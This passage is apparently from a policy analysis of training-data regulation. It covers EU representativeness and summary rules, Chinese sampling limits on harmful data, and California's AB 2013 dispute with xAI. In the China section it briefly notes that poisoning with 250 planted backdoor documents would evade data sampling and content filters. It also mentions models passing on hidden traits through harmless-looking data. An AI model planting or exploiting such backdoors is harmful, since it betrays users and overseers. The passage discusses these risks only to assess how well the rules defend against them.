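Reporting the groups separately helps, but ten cancers are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. If the program found nine of them, its true detection rate on darker skin could plausibly lie between 60 and 98 per cent. The same 90 per cent result on lighter skin would give a range of about 85 to 94 per cent. To reduce the margin of error for darker skin to five percentage points, the company would need about 140 cancers on darker skin in the test set. At one cancer in ten lesions, that means 1,400 images for testing alone, almost three times as many as it has in total.

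The company would therefore have trouble justifying its dataset for general use, and the obvious fix is to buy or collect more images of darker skin. Copying the existing 500 might help with training, but it wouldn't improve the test, because the copies contain no new patients. The company could also narrow the program's intended purpose to lighter skin. The same 10,000 images would then look much more representative, but people with darker skin would lose a tool that might have helped them, and a busy clinic might use it on them anyway.

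### Sensitive data for finding bias

To compare the groups, the company has to know which patients have darker skin. That can reveal ethnic origin, and EU data-protection law bans the processing of such information unless a specific exception applies. The AI Act originally supplied one in Article 10(5), the subject of van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. The July 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and replaced it with a new Article 4a. The conditions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, are strict:

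- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse, protects the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access.
- No other party gets access to the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed them.

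Hacker and colleagues had wanted the law to make clear that such an exception lifts only the special ban, so a provider still needs an ordinary legal basis to use personal data.

The deletion rule protects patients, but it makes the results harder to check. OMB wanted qualified outsiders to be able to redo an influential analysis. A company that has deleted its skin-tone labels can't easily repeat the comparison when it later updates the classifier, and an outside researcher could never have run it on the same data.

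The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also lets organisations that use those systems, and developers of other AI systems and models, process sensitive data to find and correct serious bias, though it doesn't require them to do so. Hacker and colleagues had argued for a wider exception because low-risk systems can discriminate too, and developers afraid of breaking data-protection law may choose not to test for bias. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, lists the processing of sensitive data among the safeguards that the amendment weakens or complicates. This concern is reasonable, since more companies will now hold information about people's ethnicity or health. But testing whether a program misses cancer on darker skin requires data on patients' skin colour.

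### The public summary of training content

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The main aim is to help people, especially copyright holders, enforce rights they already have. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a form for these summaries, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. How much a developer must disclose depends on where the data came from.

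| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one and normally a link to it, plus a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
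| Users | Whether it used their data, and from which products |
| Other AI models | The names of general-purpose models on the market that generated training data |

Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Open-source models need a summary too. The form covers every stage of training, so a developer that adds a small batch of text at the end, as in the experiments with stories about AI, has to include it. However, the form would not reveal 250 malicious documents.

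The thresholds let developers leave out a lot of detail. A public dataset counts as "large" only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind, so a developer that used 40 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them. The middle option for reporting the amount of text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. The developer also doesn't have to reveal the mix of sources. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site.

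The Commission says it had to protect trade secrets. Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the form, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission "watered down" the detail by replacing exact figures on size and composition with broad ranges. The list of domains still gives outsiders useful information, since a newspaper that found its domain there would know that the developer had trained on its articles.

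### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four public summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google described their data only very briefly in the documents accompanying their 2025 models.

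Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 per cent. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A high score does not always mean that an outsider learns much, because the scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. The image company Bria scored 87 per cent for transparency partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the form asks very little.

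More summaries appeared before enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the earlier scores, graded them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave them mostly a C for transparency and between a C-minus and a D for usefulness. The group found no developer that listed the websites it crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages they used. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, while Google covered broad model families in one document. The only summary the group found from a Chinese developer was MiniMax's.

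OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model went on sale in the EU that September, shows how little information a completed form can contain. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl. In the field for the top 10 per cent of domains, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". For the question about whether it has licences from rights holders, it ticks a box marked "other", which isn't on the Commission's form, instead of "yes" or "no". It dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, but doesn't explain who collected the early material.

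Some answers are more informative. OpenAI discloses that it used ChatGPT and Codex conversations, subject to users' settings, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training data. The subliminal-learning experiments suggest that it is worth knowing which models generated the data, because a model can pass on traits through data that look harmless.

Maynard, who compared several summaries on a personal website, notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources. A blank answer means "not stated" rather than "no". The developers of Apertus reported that they used public datasets and ran no crawler of their own. The European Commission promises rights holders "detailed information regarding the data scraped from online sources" in its *General FAQ*. But a newspaper can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether the company scraped its site, and the missing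 domain list looks like a plain failure to follow the form.

### Enforcement and the postponement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the summary form correctly and can request corrections, but it won't check whether the developer trained on a particular book or article. Models on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

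Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Blankvoort and colleagues had worried that the office would put other duties ahead of the summaries, and it does have competing work. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

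Article 10 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, which would include the skin-lesion classifier.

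The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up authorities to enforce the rules. Businesses had lobbied for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules that September. Hacker and colleagues also recommended adjusting the deadlines, in a study supported by the German AI Association, an industry group.

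Some delay was reasonable because the standards were late, and companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But the delay has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its provider later changes the design significantly. A company that starts selling a poorly tested classifier in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same design without ever meeting Article 10, though the medical-device rules would still apply.

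Once the duties begin, anyone with grounds to think that a provider has broken them can complain to a national authority, which can impose fines as large as the Commission's. The complainant doesn't have to be an "affected person", which the Information Quality Act does require. But patients seldom know what data a program was trained on, so most complaints will probably come from competitors, researchers and campaign groups.

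### Hacker's case for regulating the data

Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, argued for a law of this kind before the AI Act existed. *A legal framework for AI* (Hacker, 2021) argues that training data create risks to quality, equality and innovation, and that EU law dealt adequately with only some of them. Data-protection law is at best a partial answer, because lawyers dispute when it applies to training data. Hacker therefore proposed separate quality rules for datasets, with particular attention to discrimination, that would apply to both personal and non-personal data.

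The skin-lesion example shows why this approach is attractive. The company can count its 500 images before anyone is hurt. A patient whose cancer the program missed might be able to sue, but only after she was harmed and only if she could show that the program worked worse on people like her.

The usual objections to the standard are that it is too vague to follow and repeats other rules. Hacker and colleagues heard both when they interviewed companies and civil-society groups in 2025. They also identified "vague compliance" and "calculated non-compliance" as ways companies might respond. They held only 15 interviews and a workshop, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. Most participants supported the AI Act's aims, and the civil-society groups warned against weakening it.

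Vagueness is a drawback, but a precise number could be worse. The invented dataset would pass a rule that at least 5 per cent of images must show darker skin, even though it can't support a useful test. "Sufficiently representative" at least requires the company to explain why its data are good enough for its intended patients.

The complaint about duplication is stronger for medical devices. EU device law already requires a clinical evaluation and evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. Hacker and colleagues would regulate AI in such products by updating the law for each sector, which would spare companies a second set of paperwork. But the updated law would have to require separate results for different groups of patients, or a clinical evaluation could report only the same reassuring overall figure of 88 per cent.

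Hacker has also criticised the final version of Article 10. With Kilian and Costas, he argues that its references to discrimination law are misleading, because the EU's top court has extended that law to preparatory steps only under narrow conditions, which assembling training data internally will often not meet. They suggest independent criteria for the make-up and balance of a dataset. They also point out that adjusting a model's outputs can reduce bias better than changing the data. A provider should therefore have a defence if it can show that it dealt with an imbalance at a later stage.

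That fits the experiments on filtering and toxic text, in which the data alone were a poor guide to the finished model. For the classifier, the company could lower the threshold for raising an alarm on darker skin, which would catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. This might cost far less than thousands of new training images. The company would still need better data, however, because with ten cancers in the test set it couldn't tell whether the new threshold had worked. The requirements for testing data are therefore the most defensible part of Article 10.

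## China's numerical limits on harmful training data

In the European Union, each provider has to argue that its data are "sufficiently representative". Chinese regulators and standards bodies have set percentages for a different quality, limiting how much illegal or harmful material the training data may contain.

### Article 7 and the word "ensure"

The main legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 2023. It covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not those that develop a model without offering it to the public.

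Article 7 covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data and increase its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. This last requirement comes close to OMB's idea of quality, but it applies to private developers.

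The first draft was stricter. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which regulators published in April 2023 and DigiChina translated, required providers to be able to "ensure" those four qualities. No developer could do that for trillions of tokens. The final wording is achievable but very loose, since deleting one false page makes a company's data more accurate.

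The final text also dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Regulators instead apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws are silent, they can issue warnings or public criticism, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### The 5 per cent rule and the sample of 4,000

The numbers come from technical standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first set in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Together they describe five checks:

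1. Before collecting from a source, the provider samples it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful, the provider may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, the provider samples the material from each source again and excludes any source above 5 per cent.
3. The provider filters all the data, using keywords, classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) or human spot checks.
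4. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must pass.
5. Software examines at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent must pass.

All five were requirements in 2024. The 2025 standard keeps the last two only in an appendix of reference methods, but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video.

The rule's effect depends on what counts as a source, which can be a single domain name or a whole open-source dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 websites of equal size, and 40 of them consist entirely of banned material. If the provider collected the sites one by one, it would have to reject those 40. If it collected the dataset as a single source, the dataset would pass because only 4 per cent of its content is banned, and only later filtering could remove the 40 sites. The rule can also exclude a lot of acceptable text, because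 it bars an entire forum if 6 per cent of the posts are harmful. The experiments with 4chan text suggest that even some of the harmful posts might make a model easier to correct.

The rules on records are more practical. A provider needs a licence for open-source data, collection records for data it collected itself, and records of users' permission to use their conversations. If it buys data, it needs a contract and the seller's evidence of its source, quality and safety. It may not collect web pages whose owners have barred crawlers. To check the collection records, an assessor draws at least 1,000 items and looks for details such as timestamps and source information.

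Providers must also train and test their annotators, the people who label training examples, and must not let the same person label and review the same task. TC260 required providers to give annotators enough time for each task, a sensible rule that the 2025 standard omits. Reviewers sample every batch of labels meant to teach the model ordinary tasks, and the provider must redo the labelling if they find an inaccuracy or discard the batch if they find illegal or harmful content.

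### What counts as harmful

Both standards list the same 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to national security or the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
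| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition, breaches of business ethics |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, misuse of someone's likeness, defamation, breaches of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in services such as medical information and counselling |

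The 5 per cent rule mainly concerns the first four groups, so it leaves out most ordinary mistakes. A page with the wrong date for a battle passes as clean unless the error is harmful. Even in the last group, content counts as inaccurate only if it is grossly inconsistent with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". Article 7 names truth, accuracy and objectivity, but the standards set no percentage for any of them.

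The keyword lists show a similar priority. A provider's list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. There is no minimum for privacy or commercial violations. The academics Zou and Zhang likewise describe the Interim Measures as focused particularly on the safety and security of information content.

### A corpus of ten billion documents

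Suppose 4 per cent of a developer's ten billion documents contain something on the list. The corpus meets the 96 per cent threshold, yet it contains 400 million failing documents. The software check allows only 2 per cent of documents to fail, so this corpus would pass both checks only if the software missed about half of the failing documents. With perfect software, the limit would be 200 million.

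A sample of 4,000 items is good for detecting faults spread through the data, and it works about equally well for a corpus of any size. If 5 per cent of documents were bad, the corpus would pass the manual check less than once in 500 tries. However, a company that does its own sampling could cheat by drawing new samples until one passed. If 4.5 per cent of documents were bad, each sample would have about a 1 in 15 chance of passing, and a company that drew ten would have about an even chance of getting at least one pass.

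The sample is almost useless against the 250 planted documents of the poisoning experiments. The chance that 4,000 random items include at least one of them is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{10^{10}}\right)^{4000} \approx \frac{4000 \times 250}{10^{10}} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The software check covers a billion documents and would include about 25 of the planted ones. But a program that looks for banned content would probably not flag a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

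The 2025 standard addresses this danger separately by requiring providers to regularly inspect the model itself for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning. That is a better approach than sampling the data, but it has no pass mark, and the assessor reviews the provider's technical plans and records instead of testing the model for backdoors.

### Filing, and what inspectors found

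Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Providers submit the assessment report when they file, so they have to deal with the standards' thresholds before they can launch lawfully.

Under the 2024 document, a provider may assess itself, but at least three responsible people must sign the report. The provider marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. If it misses a threshold, it can explain how another measure achieves the same effect or describe how it plans to meet the requirement later, and the overall conclusion becomes "partially met". TC260 does not specify whether regulators will accept such a filing.

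By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to a notice from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 applications that call a filed model through an interface had registered with local offices. The notice doesn't give the number of refusals, which is needed to judge how strict the process is.

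In April 2026, Chinese authorities began a campaign that targeted services that had not filed or registered as required, according to 法商实验室's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). By September, regulators had taken action against more than 2,400 websites and apps for various kinds of AI misuse. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie had tightened their review of training and output content. This is the regulator's own account, and it includes no measurements of the data.

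The best evidence on compliance comes from police inspections of filed and registered services during 2026. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. The police did not publish the number of companies inspected or name any of them, and a "problem" could be anything from a missing form to a stolen dataset. Still, these companies had already been through filing or registration, so those procedures evidently failed to stop many problems.

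The police cyber bureau reached much the same conclusion in a statement carried by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), which called filing "an entry procedure, not proof of safety". The bureau found that most operators still concentrated on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over how data moved and what it was used for. It wants companies to keep records that let an inspector trace where data came from, and warned that a company may be penalised if it cannot prove it followed its own policy.

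Outsiders can check very little of this. Under the Interim Measures, users may complain to regulators (Article 18) and providers must explain their data sources and labelling rules to inspectors (Article 19), but the public has no right to the same explanation. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found that only 31 had published safety results that could be matched to the model, nine of them by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have done more tests privately.

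Even some of the rules are hard to obtain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated a draft of a companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but noted that it had found no public full text of the final version.

### What a percentage can enforce

China has the kind of measurable standard that Stumborg wanted for American federal data. A company can tell when it has failed, and an inspector can draw another 4,000 items and compare the result. One person spending two minutes on each item could finish the check in about 17 working days, a trivial cost for any company able to train a large model. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard. Their involvement probably made it more practical, but they also had an obvious interest in limits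 they could meet.

A numerical limit might also protect companies that comply with it. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft policy under which reasonable and necessary measures could reduce or remove a company's liability for what its AI produces, as reported in 第一财经's *国家数据局征求意见：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益* (2026). A passing sample would be an obvious piece of evidence for a company to offer in court.

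The percentages are only as precise as the categories being counted. Two reviewers could examine the same 4,000 documents and disagree about which ones breach "business ethics" or harm the national image. One might fail 3 per cent and the other 6, so the result would depend on the reviewer. Georgetown's translators also think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are, given that Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

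The standards' political content is a more serious objection. An accurate report about a famine or a corrupt official could count as harming the national image, and a flattering falsehood might pass. A developer could therefore raise its pass rate by removing true documents, which would leave its model with less information about the subject. In the United States, the dispute over the CDC's vaccine page showed how much a standard of objectivity depends on the officials who apply it, but the Chinese standards make political acceptability part of the definition of harmful data.

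The rules do limit one side effect, excessive refusals. A model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions it is supposed to answer, and that set must include questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss these subjects. But the answers must also avoid the 31 risks, so the rule protects only discussion within the permitted limits.

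The checks also mostly cover what is visible in a document. Keywords and classifiers can find an insult or an extremist slogan, but not a plausible false claim about a drug or a trait hidden in a list of numbers generated by another model. The police complain that companies focus on reducing models' wrong outputs, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

Sampling is still a reasonable method. Another country could keep the numerical limits but replace China's list of harmful content with faults that reviewers can recognise reliably, such as private phone numbers or files without a recorded source. Such a limit would be fairly easy to enforce, but it wouldn't ensure that the training data is accurate.

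## California's training-data disclosure law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, but it does not limit how much of that data may be false or harmful. The governor signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, is asking the courts to block the law. The courts have not made a final decision, but the arguments show which constitutional limits any American law on training data would face.

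### Twelve items and no standard

AB 2013 now stands in the California Civil Code as *Civil Code section 3111*. It requires a developer to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website, covering at least these points:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates will do
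- the types of data points
- whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified them, and why
- the period of collection, and whether it is continuing
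- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

None of the twelve items on the list requires developers to disclose how accurate or representative the data are, though the item on cleaning comes closest. Six items begin with "whether", and several of these have obvious answers for a model trained on the open web. Its training data will contain copyrighted text and personal information, and the developer will have cleaned the data somehow.

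The duty applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whether free or paid, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies a system. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or operating aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal body. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that it does not exempt small companies or open-weight models. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model and puts it online therefore seems to have the same duty as OpenAI. However, the law covers only data "used by the developer", so the hobbyist may not have to disclose what the original company trained on.

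AB 2013 does not set a penalty. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. That law lets public prosecutors treat a breach of almost any other statute as unfair competition and seek up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear whether a court would count a missing summary as one violation or as one for every Californian who used the product. Private plaintiffs can sue under the same law only if they have lost money or property, and someone who only wanted to read a summary has lost neither. AB 2013 has no equivalent of a request for correction, so a reader who thinks a summary is wrong can only complain to the Attorney General.

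### What OpenAI and xAI published

OpenAI's statement describes its systems as a group. Popular AI reports that the statement dates the start of data collection to around 2018 and sorts the data into broad categories, including public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's statement also lists broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

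Readers can learn a little from these disclosures about where training data comes from. For example, they can learn that users are one of OpenAI's sources, which may matter to someone deciding what to type into ChatGPT. But a description that covers all of a company's systems doesn't show which data was used to train which model. An illustrator who wonders whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings finds out only that xAI used the public internet, and AB 2013 does not expressly require a list of individual works.

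The categories reveal even less about quality. "Public internet data" could mean medical journals or 4chan, and in practice probably means some of both.

The 2018 date seems to conflict with OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra, which dates its crawled data from about March 2013. Both dates could be right if OpenAI later obtained pages that somebody else had crawled. A reader with both documents at least knows to ask about the difference, which is a small point in favour of making companies publish them.

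### The trade-secret claim

xAI filed its suit on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It set out its arguments the following month in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued.

One of xAI's arguments rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them meet this definition. In xAI's example, many developers would take court rulings from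 the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the Government Publishing Office, might train a better model. A rival that learned of the source could copy the idea.

xAI argues that this is a taking under either of two tests. Under the simpler one, the owner of a secret has the right to keep others out, publication destroys that right completely, and so the state has taken the property outright. The other is a balancing test from 1978, in which a court weighs the law's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of what the government did. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and says it expected ordinary trade-secret law to protect its investment.

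xAI's argument about expectations is weaker for the newer models. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that the company could not reasonably expect secrecy for pesticide test data it gave the EPA after Congress had passed a law allowing disclosure. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after AB 2013 had become law. xAI could answer that Monsanto submitted its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, whereas nobody needs a licence to offer a chatbot.

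A bigger difficulty for xAI is that it has already posted a disclosure which, by its own account, "does not reveal its trade secrets". If that disclosure satisfies the law, California has taken nothing from xAI. xAI worries that the state will find it inadequate and demand more. California replies that AB 2013 doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to the summary in MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*. That position helps the state in court, but it would make it awkward for the Attorney General to later demand the names of particular datasets.

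LawAI, a research institute on AI law, contrasts AB 2013 with SB 53, California's safety law for the largest developers, which expressly lets companies redact trade secrets. A similar clause in AB 2013 would make a takings claim harder to win. It could also leave little information in the summaries, because a company that considers nearly everything about its data secret would redact nearly all of it.

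### Compelled speech and vagueness

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, including the right not to disclose facts. xAI argues that AB 2013 compels it to publish particular content, and that California must therefore meet the most demanding constitutional test. It also argues that the law discriminates by viewpoint because it exempts security and aviation systems but not, for example, models for creative writing. The viewpoint argument is unconvincing because the exemptions are based on the type of product, not on the opinions it expresses.

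xAI's argument about bias is more serious. A legislative analysis of the bill said that transparency about training data would help to "identify and mitigate biases". xAI sees this as an attempt to influence what Grok says by targeting its training data, and warns that developers may drop datasets that officials might consider biased. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, replies that bias in this context is a technical fault. For example, a model trained only on weekday traffic will be wrong about weekends. xAI's fear has some basis, because people who complain about biased chatbots often mean political bias. But section 3111 doesn't mention bias or prohibit any data source.

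xAI also calls the law too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and the company says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages. The twelve items are also only a minimum. This is a fair complaint about the drafting, although so far the vagueness has probably helped developers, because it lets them offer a few broad categories as a summary.

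### The rulings so far

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California refused to suspend the law. Popular AI reports that he treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied an intermediate level of scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". The example about legal text illustrates the problem, because it describes what some developer might do and doesn't identify anything xAI used. A company can't reveal a trade secret in a public filing without destroying its secrecy, but courts regularly accept such evidence under seal.

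Loring (2026), a lawyer writing for the firm Jones Walker, stresses that the judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. The ruling did not establish that AB 2013 is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The state answered in July that the summaries give consumers factual information for choosing between models, which makes them "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In its reply in September, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect.

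At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is natural because the law's list of required disclosures begins with "including, but not limited to". Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over, but developers still have to publish their disclosures.

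### Why a quality standard would be harder to defend

The Information Quality Act never raised these issues because it regulates the government's own speech, such as what the EPA publishes. The Supreme Court held in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) that the Free Speech Clause doesn't restrict government speech. Private developers, however, have free-speech rights against the government. If Congress applied the Act's "objectivity" standard to a company's training data, the company could challenge the standard itself, which no federal agency could do.

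How strictly a court examines such a law depends on the kind of speech and the kind of duty. Three tests matter here.

| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Required disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
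| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Restrictions on commercial speech, and required commercial disclosures that don't fit *Zauderer* | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most rules based on the content of other speech | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

A disclosure duty has a reasonable chance of being reviewed under the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally argues for free-speech protections, sides with California on this point. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports relaxed review for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and says xAI's lawyers made the same comparison when arguing about trade secrets.

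California can also rely on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit treated the reports Oregon requires from drug manufacturers as commercial speech. That support may not last. xAI (2026) filed a Supreme Court brief opposing the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in a drug-industry case that appears to be *Stolfi*.

The best precedent for xAI is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), about a California law that made social media companies report how they handled certain kinds of controversial content. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech. The judges objected that companies had to describe their practices "in language prescribed by the State" (quoted in Reason) and so implicitly give opinions on what they should moderate. AB 2013 mostly avoids this problem because developers choose their own words. It comes closest to the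 problem where developers must explain why they cleaned their data. A developer that writes "we removed political misinformation" takes a position on what counts as misinformation, whereas "we removed duplicate pages" is a purely factual statement.

A duty to train only on accurate or objective material probably wouldn't qualify for review under *Zauderer*, because that test is for laws that make a company disclose facts, and a quality standard would restrict what the company may use. Most training text also isn't commercial speech, since novels, news reports and forum arguments don't advertise anything. The state could therefore easily face strict scrutiny, and would have to defend its judgment of what is true.

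It could do that for some errors, such as a wrong drug dose, but the federal government's official answer on vaccines and autism changed overnight in November 2025. The Supreme Court also refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it is false in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which struck down a law against lying about military medals. An objectivity requirement would be even harder to defend, because the Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

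Courts have been reluctant to impose a duty of accuracy even when an error caused serious physical harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts much as they use a compass. A general-purpose chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains mushrooms and the chart when it calculates a dose, and it isn't clear which comparison a court would choose.

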